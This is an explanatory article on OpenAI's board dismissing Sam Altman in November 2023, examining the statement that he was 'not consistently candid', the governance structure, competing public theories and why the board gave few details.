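# The OpenAI board's "not consistently candid" statement of November 2023

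## What was OpenAI's board, and what did its statement say?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of directors of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. The directors justified the decision in a short post on the company's website, writing that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had left the board.

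People kept arguing about the charge long after Altman's return. A law firm investigated it, former directors tried to supply the missing details in interviews, and by 2026 witnesses had testified about it under oath. The board's wording is hard to understand without knowing how unusual the board was.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and other Silicon Valley figures founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a program that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, and make sure everyone benefited from it. Money ran short early. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, the founders pledged $1 billion between them, but by OpenAI's account only about $130 million arrived.

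OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary to get round the problem, which it called a "capped-profit" company. The subsidiary could take investors' money and pay them a return, up to a limit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any return beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

The investors' money did not buy them control. The nonprofit's board ran the subsidiary, and every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the company's obligation to its Charter, a published set of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time. Directors who did hold one could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might pull apart, and that covered any decision to pay investors at all.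 By November 2023 Microsoft had put in more than $10 billion and had no seat on the board. (OpenAI has since changed the arrangement. As OpenAI's *Our structure* explains, since October 2025 a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation, whose shareholders own ordinary stock with no cap.)

OpenAI's founders registered the nonprofit in Delaware, where directors owe their corporation fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who look after something on others' behalf. Lawyers writing in LegalTech News (2024) set out the two main ones. The duty of care requires directors to be reasonably informed of the important facts before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Delaware courts apply much the same standards to nonprofits as to businesses.

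The directors of an ordinary startup ultimately owe their duties to its stockholders, but OpenAI's nonprofit had none. Its certificate of incorporation, filed with California's charity registry as part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), ruled out capital stock and irrevocably committed its property to charitable purposes. The directors therefore owed their loyalty to the nonprofit and its mission. The Charter stated that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

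It is unclear how far a court would let directors go on that basis. The lawyers in LegalTech News doubted that a board could lawfully put the interests of all humanity first, to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees. No judge had ruled on the point when they wrote. Shareholders who dislike what a board has done can normally vote the directors out, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, but OpenAI's investors had no such vote.

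### Four votes out of six

On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and worked there, Brockman as president and chairman of the board and Sutskever as chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, making four votes against Altman.

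Under the bylaws of January 2016, four of the six directors could remove a director without holding a meeting. The directors were also the nonprofit's "members", a role that in other nonprofits may belong to a much wider group, and the members could remove any director "with or without cause". They could do so by written consent, signed by as many members as would be needed to win a vote with everyone present, and did not have to notify the others beforehand.

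The rules for the same people acting as a board were stricter. A board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to each director by telephone or electronic message, and a written decision without a meeting needed every director's agreement. Dismissing Altman as chief executive was formally up to the board, which could remove any officer, again with or without cause. But once the four had used their power as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board, they were the only directors left and could make further decisions unanimously. This order of events is inferred from the rules. The rules may also have changed by 2023. The 2016 bylaws capped the board at seven, but OpenAI later had nine directors, so at least that limit had presumably been amended. Both The Economist and BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* described a simple majority as sufficient in November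 2023.

A year earlier, four votes would not have been enough. The technology writer John Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. He found that three members left in 2023. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, left in January, though this became public only in March. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, resigned on 23 March. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left on 13 July to run for president, and none of the three was replaced.

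Hoffman said publicly that he left the board to avoid the appearance of a conflict, because he had co-founded a rival AI company, Inflection. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it. Semafor's sources also said that Altman had tried to add directors in the months before his dismissal. If they were right, Altman had helped to shrink the board to a size at which four directors could dismiss him, and had failed to enlarge it before they did.

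Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. One more vote would not have changed the outcome, since the four directors who fired Altman would still have been a majority of seven. If two had stayed and both had sided with Altman, the four would have been one vote short of a majority. A seventh director might still have talked the others out of it, and Semafor suggested that Hoffman had the stature to do so.

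### The wording

Most of the announcement that OpenAI (2023) posted that Friday was typical of a company changing its chief executive. Under the heading "OpenAI announces leadership transition", it stated that Altman "will depart" and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over in the interim. It included a full paragraph of praise for Murati, and the directors were "grateful for Sam's many contributions". Brockman would be "stepping down as chairman" but would keep a job at the company. Readers had to compare the list of remaining directors with the old one to notice that he had also lost his board seat. The reasons for removing Altman took up two sentences, 45 words in all.

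In the first of them, the directors wrote that Altman's departure followed "a deliberative review process by the board", which asserts that they had looked into something and thought about it before acting. The lawyers in LegalTech News took the phrase as a message about the duty of care, meant to put on record that the directors had informed themselves first. The phrase includes no details that would let a reader check this, such as how long the review took, whether it involved interviews or outside counsel, or whether Altman had a chance to respond. "The board" here refers to only four of its six members, since Altman and Brockman had no part in the review. The same lawyers had doubts about the process, and cited Brockman's exclusion and the fact that Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public. Those facts seem to bear more on how the directors prepared for the aftermath than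 on how thoroughly they had examined Altman's conduct.

According to the statement, the board's review "concluded" that Altman was not consistently candid, so the directors presented this as a finding and not as a suspicion. They confined it to his dealings with the board, and made no claim that he had misled investors, staff, regulators or the public. The word "consistently" implies that Altman lapsed more than once but was candid some of the time, without indicating how often. The description could fit a chief executive who was candid with the board anywhere from one time in ten to nine times in ten.

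"Candid" is also less precise than it looks. For a chief executive, candor means telling the board, accurately and unprompted, what it needs to know to oversee the company. Someone who answers every question truthfully can still fall short by waiting to be asked. Suppose a software firm has just lost its largest customer, and at the next board meeting a director asks how sales are going. The chief executive might lie and say that every customer has renewed, or might say truthfully that new contracts reached a record last quarter, which leaves the directors believing something false. Or perhaps nobody asks, the chief executive doesn't mention the loss, and the directors learn about it from the annual accounts. If any of these happened more than once, a board could fairly write that its chief executive had not been consistently candid.

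Lying, misleading by omission and failing to inform are very different accusations, though, and they call for different evidence. Proving a lie requires knowing what the executive said and what the executive knew at the time. Misleading by omission depends on the impression the directors took away, and people who sat through the same meeting may remember that differently. A failure to inform can be judged only against a standard for what a board should hear about and how soon. An executive might miss that standard through haste, or because they honestly thought the matter was too small to mention. The directors neither alleged an intent to deceive nor ruled it out, and a reader in November 2023 could not tell which kind of failing they meant.

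The sentence ends with the claimed effect, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", which ties the charge to the directors' legal duties. Directors learn about a company mainly from what its managers choose to tell them. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave every director the right to inspect the books and records, but a director has to suspect something before knowing which records to ask for. The bylaws also protected directors who relied in good faith on what officers told them, but if the chief executive's reports were unreliable, the directors could hardly meet their duty of care.

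The complaint makes sense even if the lack of candor caused no other harm. But "hindering" is much weaker than "preventing", and the directors named no decision that they would have made differently with better information. The meaning of "responsibilities" is a little clearer, because the post closes by describing the board's fundamental responsibility as advancing OpenAI's mission and preserving the principles of its Charter. On that reading, a lack of candor about almost anything important, from a product launch to a conflict of interest, could have hindered the board.

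The second sentence is the shortest and the hardest to dispute, because it describes the directors' state of mind: "The board no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI." The bylaws required no cause for removal, so this sentence alone would have been sufficient, and a more cautious board might have published only that. The directors also gave a reason, which was a factual claim about Altman's honesty, or something close to it, that other people would want to see supported.

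The board gave no evidence for its claim in the post. It named no incident and didn't specify what Altman had been less than candid about. It cited no documents, although Sutskever had by then compiled memos on Altman's conduct for fellow directors. It neither accused Altman of a crime or financial wrongdoing nor ruled either out. When Altman returned, CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* noted that the directors had "never elaborated further".

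The directors wrote almost nothing about AI safety in the post. The word "safety" appears twice, both times in descriptions of Murati's job. They mentioned the mission repeatedly, which readers who already believed that the board and Altman had fallen out over dangerous technology could take as support. But the directors did not write that Altman had endangered the mission or released a product too quickly, nor did they rule out safety as a factor. By itself, the text supports a narrower reading, that four directors had concluded they could not rely on their chief executive to inform them accurately or fully, and would not say on what subjects.

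### 16 to 22 November 2023

- Thursday 16 November: The four directors vote to dismiss Altman and to make Murati interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book. The Verge Today (2026) has all four signing a document that day, which would fit the written-consent procedure in the bylaws.
- Friday 17 November: The board tells Altman, then Brockman, and publishes the statement. Murati takes over. Brockman resigns from the company within hours.
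- Sunday 19 November: The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, Sutskever among them, put their names to a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigns.
- Tuesday 21 November: Shear's time as interim chief ends, by the dates in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late that evening in San Francisco, OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return.
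- Wednesday 22 November: Altman is chief executive again, without a seat on the board. The new board consists of Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to stay.

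## How did outsiders interpret the statement at the time?

Many people who read the statement on 17 November assumed that Altman had done something very bad. Companies usually let a departing chief executive go quietly. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) listed the usual options as faint praise, silence, or a euphemism like "spending more time with their family". OpenAI's directors included faint praise, but only after accusing Altman of not being "consistently candid".

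John Gruber of the blog Daring Fireball, in *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023), called the wording "absolutely scathing" by the standards of corporate boards and noted widespread speculation about a scandal. The software developer Michael Tsai wrote in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) that the statement sounded like "something really bad" and that he could not tell whether Brockman was involved.

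This first reaction was reasonable, but it relied on a rule of thumb from ordinary companies, where lawyers and publicists review every word. A board can avoid embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit by giving a dull reason or none, so directors who publish an accusation presumably have a serious complaint and can prove it. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) drew much the same inference, that such a stark announcement suggested more than a disagreement about business. But OpenAI's four directors could have written the same two sentences simply because they had stopped trusting their chief executive.

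*OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that OpenAI declined to answer questions about what the lack of candor concerned. Microsoft also declined to comment on the charge, Fortune (2023) reported, on a day when its shares fell 1.7% and lost nearly $47 billion in value. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told O'Brien that the trouble seemed to lie with "the individual in question" and not with the technology or the business. Curran was guessing, as other outsiders were, but this interpretation was closer to the statement's wording than most.

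### Crime and scandal

Commenters on web forums wondered about embezzlement, securities fraud or a sex scandal. They had no evidence beyond the tone of the statement, and its wording fitted some of these theories poorly. A board that dismissed someone for harassment would be unlikely to cite his communications with the board, unless he had also lied to the directors about it.

The first official clue came on Saturday morning, 18 November, when Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent staff a memo. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed it in full. Lightcap wrote that managers could "say definitively" that the board had not made its decision because of "malfeasance" or anything about the company's finances, business, safety, security or handling of private data. He called the cause "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the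 board".

Lightcap's account was second-hand. He told staff that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that managers had since had several conversations with the directors. Two days later he signed the employee letter, and his name is second in the copy reproduced in *OpenAI*, a list of the known facts that the blogger Zvi compiled that Monday. The signatories complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests for specifics. It is a little unclear how managers who had been unable to get the facts could so firmly rule out so many reasons for the decision. The directors may have told them little beyond what the decision was not about.

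Even so, the memo was good evidence against the most serious theories. Executives who expected to go on running the company would have been reckless to deny a crime that might come to light within days. It was weaker evidence on everything else, because former directors later complained of an undisclosed financial interest and inaccurate information about safety processes, which are hard to separate from the "financial" and "safety" practices the memo had ruled out. Lightcap's explanation was also gentler than the board's. He described a breakdown in communication, which can be both sides' fault, whereas the directors had blamed Altman.

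CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) reported that by Monday, bettors thought Altman was very unlikely to be charged with a crime that month. On Polymarket, a site where people bet cryptocurrency on future events, a share that would pay a dollar if prosecutors charged him by 30 November cost one cent, which implies a probability of about 1%. The price has little bearing on whether he had done anything wrong, since prosecutors seldom charge anyone within two weeks of a scandal, and traders could already read about Lightcap's memo.

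No criminal case emerged. The nearest thing to personal misconduct in the later accounts was Toner's report that executives had complained to the board about how Altman treated people. Such complaints would be serious in any workplace, but they were not what people had imagined on the Friday night.

### Chips and hardware

One theory was that Altman had been building other businesses without telling the board. The Information, a technology news site, reported that on the morning of his dismissal he had been talking to semiconductor executives, including some from the chip designer Arm, about designing chips that would make AI models cheaper to run. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, it was unclear whether Altman was representing OpenAI or a separate venture. SiliconANGLE suggested that if he had kept a separate venture from the directors, that might have prompted them to dismiss him.

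Zvi listed related projects of Altman's, including an attempt to raise tens of billions of dollars from Saudi investors for a chip company and discussions about another company that would make AI devices. Altman had also invested heavily in nuclear fusion and life extension, and had co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's eyeballs.

This theory fitted the statement's wording better than the theory that Altman had committed a crime. A chief executive who negotiates with a potential supplier has to tell the board whom he represents, and a board that finds out late could fairly complain of a lack of candor. But the reporters had shown only that Altman had other ventures. Nobody had shown that he hid them, and some of them were common knowledge. The undisclosed interest that former directors later complained about was Altman's legal ownership of the OpenAI Startup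 Fund, a venture fund that had nothing to do with designing chips.

### Safety against commerce

By Friday evening, several outlets had reported what seemed to be the explanation, that the board, and Sutskever in particular, thought Altman was moving too fast without enough regard for safety. The technology journalist Kara Swisher wrote that her sources described a "misalignment" between the profit and nonprofit sides of OpenAI. They pointed to the company's first developer conference on 6 November, where Altman had introduced a store for customized versions of ChatGPT. Swisher thought this was when he pushed "too far, too fast". Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* that, if the weekend's reporting was right, the board may have had second thoughts about ChatGPT itself.

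The theory drew on what people already knew about OpenAI and its nonprofit board. Sutskever co-led the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He defended the dismissal at a later staff meeting as "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". SiliconANGLE saw a "potential tell" in the statement's closing reference to the Charter, which commits the company to making advanced AI safe.

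But Altman's record made him hard to cast as the villain in this story. He had helped design the structure that let the board dismiss him. He had also signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and under him OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Zvi, who was very worried about AI, concluded that this was not a pure "doomer vs. accelerationist" story.

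Emmett Shear, Murati's replacement, contradicted the view that Altman had been fired over safety. In a public note on taking the job, he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting. He said the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that "their reasoning was completely different from that". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

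Shear had an obvious reason to deny a safety motive. Employees and investors feared that the new chief executive would slow the company down, and he needed them to stay. On the other hand, a safety motive would not have embarrassed him, since he had spoken in favor of slowing AI development and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5% and 50%. He had also talked to the directors, so his denial deserves more weight than the reports of unnamed people who may not have. However, his denial depended on what the directors chose to tell him, and he reportedly could not get their detailed reasoning in writing.

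Shear's denial was also narrow. He ruled out a "specific disagreement on safety", such as a quarrel over whether to release a particular model, but he did not rule out that the directors distrusted Altman and thought this dangerous because of what OpenAI was building. A person familiar with the board's thinking gave Axios almost exactly that explanation on Tuesday 21 November. The person said that no single incident had led to the dismissal, but that the majority had gradually come to doubt that Altman was being fully candid and felt they could not oversee the safe development of powerful technology if they could not believe him.

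This was the most informative thing anyone published that week, and it made little impression. It matched both the original statement and a memo the four directors had sent to staff on Sunday night, in which they blamed Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board". When Toner resigned at the end of the month, she wrote that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work down, and the WilmerHale review later found that concerns about product safety had not caused the removal. The former directors did later mention safety, but as one of the subjects on which they thought Altman had misinformed them.

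### A struggle for power

Other outsiders doubted that the dismissal had much to do with principle. At the staff meeting, employees asked Sutskever whether it was a coup. "You can call it this way," he answered, though he disagreed with the word. Swisher had reported on the first night that Sutskever was at the center of events and had won over the other directors, after growing tension with Altman and Brockman over "role and influence". She added later that evening that the directors who voted against Altman found him manipulative and headstrong. Swisher thought this sounded like a typical Silicon Valley chief executive, and she wanted specifics.

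The AI critic Gary Marcus later recalled two versions of the power theory that had crowded out the board's own explanation. Swisher's was essentially a palace coup over a difference of opinion. The other, hugely popular on X, blamed Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora ran a chatbot service, Poe, that OpenAI's new store threatened to compete with. That gave D'Angelo a conflict of interest, but the people who spread the theory offered little other evidence, and a rivalry with Quora would not explain the other three votes.

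Outsiders got better evidence on 21 November, when The New York Times reported that Altman had tried to push Toner off the board. Toner had co-written a research paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with that of its competitor Anthropic, and Altman had objected. The board had only six directors, so one departure could change who controlled the company. Zvi argued the next day that the affair was a fight for control of the board. Casey Newton's reporting in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* fits this reading. Newton learned that before the dismissal, the directors had discussed possible new members, including Bret Taylor, but could not agree on any.

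Outsiders often presented the power struggle as an alternative to the official reason, as if the directors had used "candid" as a polite cover for a feud. But both explanations can be true. A chief executive who tries to remove a director by falsely telling each of the others that their colleagues already agree is seeking power and also misleading the board. Toner later accused Altman of lying to other directors during this episode, so by her account the struggle was part of the evidence that he had not been candid.

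### "What did Ilya see?"

The most dramatic theory, that OpenAI had built something frightening, began with hints. On 16 November, the day before he was dismissed, Altman told a summit of business leaders in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times in OpenAI's history when researchers "push the veil of ignorance back", most recently "in the last couple of weeks". Rumors were already circulating about an unreleased system called Gobi, and about a joke that the company had achieved AGI internally. Zvi recorded the speculation and noted that it had no concrete evidence behind it.

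Of the four directors who removed Altman, only Sutskever worked on OpenAI's research, so people assumed that he had seen something the others had not. Fortune reported that Elon Musk, who had started a rival AI company, publicly asked what had scared Sutskever into "such drastic action". The question "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke online. Sutskever's change of position on Monday 20 November should have counted heavily against the assumption about what he had seen, even then. He said that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions, and signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Someone who had dismissed Altman to protect humanity from a new invention would be unlikely to ask for him back three days later.

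The theory nonetheless got its biggest boost on 22 November, after the deal for Altman's return. In Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), two unnamed sources described a letter in which several staff researchers had supposedly warned the board of a powerful discovery that they believed could threaten humanity. The sources called the letter and the discovery key developments before Altman's dismissal.

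The discovery involved a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-Star". Reuters' source said that the new model, given vast computing resources, could solve certain math problems at a grade-school level.

The language models of 2023 wrote fluently but often failed at problems that need several steps and have one right answer. If a model could solve such problems reliably, researchers might expect the same method to work for harder mathematics and scientific research, which could explain the fear. The Information separately reported that Q-Star had worried some staff, who thought the company lacked proper safeguards for selling such advanced models.

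Reuters was more careful than many people who repeated the story. Its sources described the letter as one factor in a longer list of the board's grievances, and its reporters had been unable to see a copy. OpenAI acknowledged in an internal message that a project called Q-Star existed. Reuters took a message from Murati to staff as partial confirmation of its account, but an OpenAI spokesperson said she had only told employees what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy.

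A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge that the board never received a letter about Q-Star and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*. Newton, in Platformer, also reported that the directors had received neither that letter nor a different one that Musk had shared online, in which supposed OpenAI staff accused Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation". On 30 November, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who said that the board had received no such letter and that it was unclear anyone had written one.

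All these people were anonymous, and readers could not tell whether the three outlets had several sources or shared the same one or two. But they were close to the board, whose members would know whether they had received a letter. Reuters' sources could have been honest and still mistaken if, for example, researchers drafted a warning but never sent it, or raised their worries less formally. The timing also supports the denials a little, because Axios' source said a day before Reuters published that no big leap in AI capability had prompted the decision. That remark cannot have been a response to the Q-Star story.

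The directors' behavior is further evidence against the theory that a technical advance had frightened them. They were under enormous pressure to justify the firing and had a legal duty to a mission concerned with dangerous AI, so a credible warning of a threat to humanity would have been their best defense. They might have kept quiet to protect research secrets, but they could have mentioned a safety emergency without describing the technology. Instead they let Shear deny that safety was the reason. In May 2024 Toner disputed the theory under her own name and blamed years of dishonesty for the firing, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*.

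Q-Star was probably real. Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, later put the probability at 87% in a market titled "Is OpenAI's Q* real?" To count as real, the project had to be the one in the Reuters story and do mathematics better or more efficiently than existing models. Some traders connected it with a later project code-named Strawberry and with o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that works through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI had not confirmed the link. If those traders were right, Reuters' sources had noticed an important line of research but were wrong about its role in the dismissal.

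### Betting on the reason

Prediction markets provide only limited evidence of what outsiders believed in November 2023, even though their prices are dated and traders lose something by being wrong. CoinDesk found about $250,000 spread over eight Polymarket contracts, mostly about what would happen next. On Monday 20 November, traders gave Altman a 10% chance of being chief executive again by the end of the year, and his return was announced two days later.

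On Manifold, people bet on why the board had fired Altman, but the results were hard to interpret at first. Anyone could add an answer, so the list included both "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", and several answers could be true together. After The New York Times reported Altman's quarrel with Toner, bettors gave a 23% chance that one such answer was a significant factor: that he had tried to compromise the independence of outside directors by reprimanding her. Because the answers overlapped, nobody could add up the percentages or read the 23% as the probability of the Toner explanation as a whole.

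By 4 December, traders in prediction markets had largely settled on the explanation that the board thought Altman was manipulating its members to get rid of Toner. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the main market, in which people had traded about 1.7 million units of play money. Apart from "we won't know", the market's top five answers were all versions of this explanation. Traders in a second market, which had mutually exclusive answers, also favoured it and clearly bet against a discovery of AGI. Traders in a third thought that Q-Star existed but was not a breakthrough and had nothing to do with the firing.

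These traders did well compared with what emerged later. They had dropped the crime and discovery theories, and Toner later described the episode they favored. But newspapers had reported that episode before the traders settled on it, so they deserve credit more for weighing the news sensibly than for foresight. They also seem to have given the episode too much weight. Toner told an interviewer in 2024 that the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing Altman when he moved against her, and that his move confirmed a distrust built up over years. Someone had entered the board's own phrase, that Altman was not consistently candid, as an answer in the main market. The market's creator disqualified the entry, and Alexander called the phrase a "non-explanation".

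## Why did the board give so few details?

The directors hid their plan to dismiss Altman until noon on Friday 17 November 2023, and afterwards they withheld the evidence behind the decision. A good reason for hiding the plan from him stopped applying once he had been told, so it does not explain why they then withheld the evidence.

### Secrecy before the vote

In *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner said the four directors were sure that if Altman had any inkling of their plan, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could act. So they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

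Sutskever gave much the same reason under oath in October 2025. Asked why he had not sent his memo about Altman to Altman himself, he said that if Altman had known of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever sent the memo to the three outside directors by self-deleting email because he worried about leaks.

The fear was reasonable because the majority was narrow. If Altman had persuaded one of the four to back him, the board would have been deadlocked three to three. By their account, he had tried to push Toner off the board weeks earlier. Sutskever changed sides within three days of the firing.

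The four directors told few people about their plan until almost the end. Court filings reviewed by GeekWire show that they told Murati the evening before. She called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. The board told Altman at noon, California time, and published the statement online immediately. Leaving Microsoft out fits the same logic, since Nadella was on good terms with Altman and might have warned him. But this reason for secrecy no longer applied after noon.

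### Haste

The directors may have run out of time to write anything better. The lawyers in LegalTech News suspected this, because the brief, badly timed announcement and the faltering response to the uproar suggested to them that any outside advice had been "cursory at best". Sutskever testified that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

However, Toner described several weeks of intensive discussion, and *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (Bloomberg News, 2023) cites a source who said directors had begun talking about removing Altman earlier in the fall. Both accounts could be right if the four directors spent weeks on whether to fire him and very little time on what to say afterwards.

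That would explain the lack of detail in Friday's statement, but it is a poor excuse for Sunday night's memo to staff, which added little. The directors already had Sutskever's memo, which was 52 pages long according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), and they could have quickly copied one example from it.

### Legal advice

Lawyers often tell boards to say as little as possible, partly because of the risk of a defamation suit. A false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation can be defamatory, while a vague judgment is much harder to sue over. If the directors had written that Altman lied to a particular colleague on a particular day, he could have tried to prove that he hadn't, but "not consistently candid" gave him much less to disprove. The risk was probably modest, since a public figure suing in the United States has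 to show that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. But even a weak lawsuit can be slow and expensive to defend.

There is little evidence that the board kept quiet for fear of a defamation suit. Toner mentioned the legal team without saying what it advised. The podcast's host said that Toner had been advised "to keep mum" around the time she resigned, during an investigation, but did not say who had advised her or what risk they had in mind. The defamation theory therefore rests mostly on how lawyers tend to behave. In one of the trial exhibits that Field describes, it is Altman who worries about being sued. He texted Murati that the directors might be "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me".

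Confidentiality is a better documented explanation, at least for the period after Altman's return. In December 2023 the board declined to elaborate because an independent investigation was under way, according to Bloomberg News. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported that Toner was still refusing to discuss specific incidents that month. Keeping quiet during an inquiry is normal, partly because witnesses who read each other's accounts may adjust their own. But the investigation was part of the deal for Altman's return, so it cannot explain the board's silence in the first four days, when staff and investors were asking for reasons.

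During those days the directors also came under legal pressure. Toner said an OpenAI lawyer warned her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would be breaching her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once. She called this an intimidation tactic. Such a warning gives a director some reason to choose her words carefully, though by Toner's account the lawyer wanted her to resign, not to keep quiet.

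### Protecting the people who had talked

The directors felt they could not reveal that Murati had given them some of the most detailed evidence against Altman, according to an extract from Keach Hagey's book quoted by the blogger Reece (2025). They had made her interim chief executive and were counting on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent one. If they had named her as a source, she would have seemed to have informed on her boss and then taken his job.

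The directors also had to consider employees other than Murati. A person familiar with the directors' thinking told Bloomberg News that employees had approached them warily, afraid of what would happen if Altman found out. Toner later said that people at OpenAI had seen Altman retaliate against critics. Leaving out names might not have protected these employees, because if only two or three people had seen an exchange, Altman could have worked out who had told the board about it.

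Protecting Murati from exposure is a decent reason for withholding some of the evidence, but as Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI #12*, it does not explain why the directors failed to give Murati herself their reasons when they asked her to take over. Her texts to Altman partly answer this objection. In the early hours of Monday 20 November, she wrote that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". But by then they were replacing her, and she was trying to get Altman back.

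Murati could have solved the problem by speaking up. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing.

Murati may not have thought that her complaints justified a dismissal. In her deposition she called them "completely management related". She also testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted", according to trial reports by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). If she held that view at the time, the directors had built their plan around a colleague who agreed with much of their evidence but not with how they acted on it.

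A bigger gap in this explanation is that the directors knew some of the most important things firsthand. They had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and they knew that Altman had given one director a false account of what another had said. They could have published either example without exposing any employees.

### Many incidents, each with an excuse

Toner said in the interview that Altman could produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any individual case (Gizmodo, 2024), but the accumulation of cases persuaded the four. In a video deposition that a jury saw in May 2026, McCauley also spoke of "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner, too, testified to a pattern of behavior rather than a single decisive act.

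This explanation for the board's silence has the most consistent support. The source quoted by Axios gave the same account before Altman returned as CEO, which makes it less likely that former directors settled on it with hindsight.

The launch of ChatGPT shows the difficulty, because someone who knew only about that incident could reasonably side with either the directors or Altman. Toner and McCauley testified that nobody had told them about the launch in advance, and McCauley called this "extremely concerning". In a filing that GeekWire describes, Altman answered that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release itself.

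A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the directors might have been surer that Altman wasn't being candid than anyone they could have told. If each of his explanations has an 80% chance of being true, someone who hears about one incident should believe him. But if there are ten incidents and the explanations are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

The figure overstates the directors' case, since the explanations were surely not independent. If Altman was chaotic and forgetful, for example, that could innocently explain many lapses at once. People building a case against their boss also tend to collect the incidents that look worst. Still, weak examples can add up to a strong case, and the directors had reason to fear that the press would pick out one example and find it trivial.

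This is a better reason for publishing several examples together than for publishing none. The directors could also have named the kinds of problem without describing any incident. McCauley's categories were resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns raised by senior leaders. That list would have fitted into one sentence, and Altman would have found it harder to explain away than a single missed email.

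### Bargaining over the words

Over the weekend the directors were also negotiating with Altman. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg News that he and the board "jockeyed over what to say publicly and when". During discussions of his possible return, Altman offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views to others while trying to get a director removed.

One person said the directors worried that an apology from Altman for one incident would make it sound like the only reason for the firing, when they thought the problems went deeper. The worry was understandable, given how they had built their case. But an apology would have given the public its first example of what the board meant, confirmed by Altman himself.

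Altman also wanted a statement from the board absolving him of wrongdoing, but the directors refused. They left the question to an investigation. The outgoing directors pushed for D'Angelo to stay on the board, partly so that someone at OpenAI would remember what had happened.

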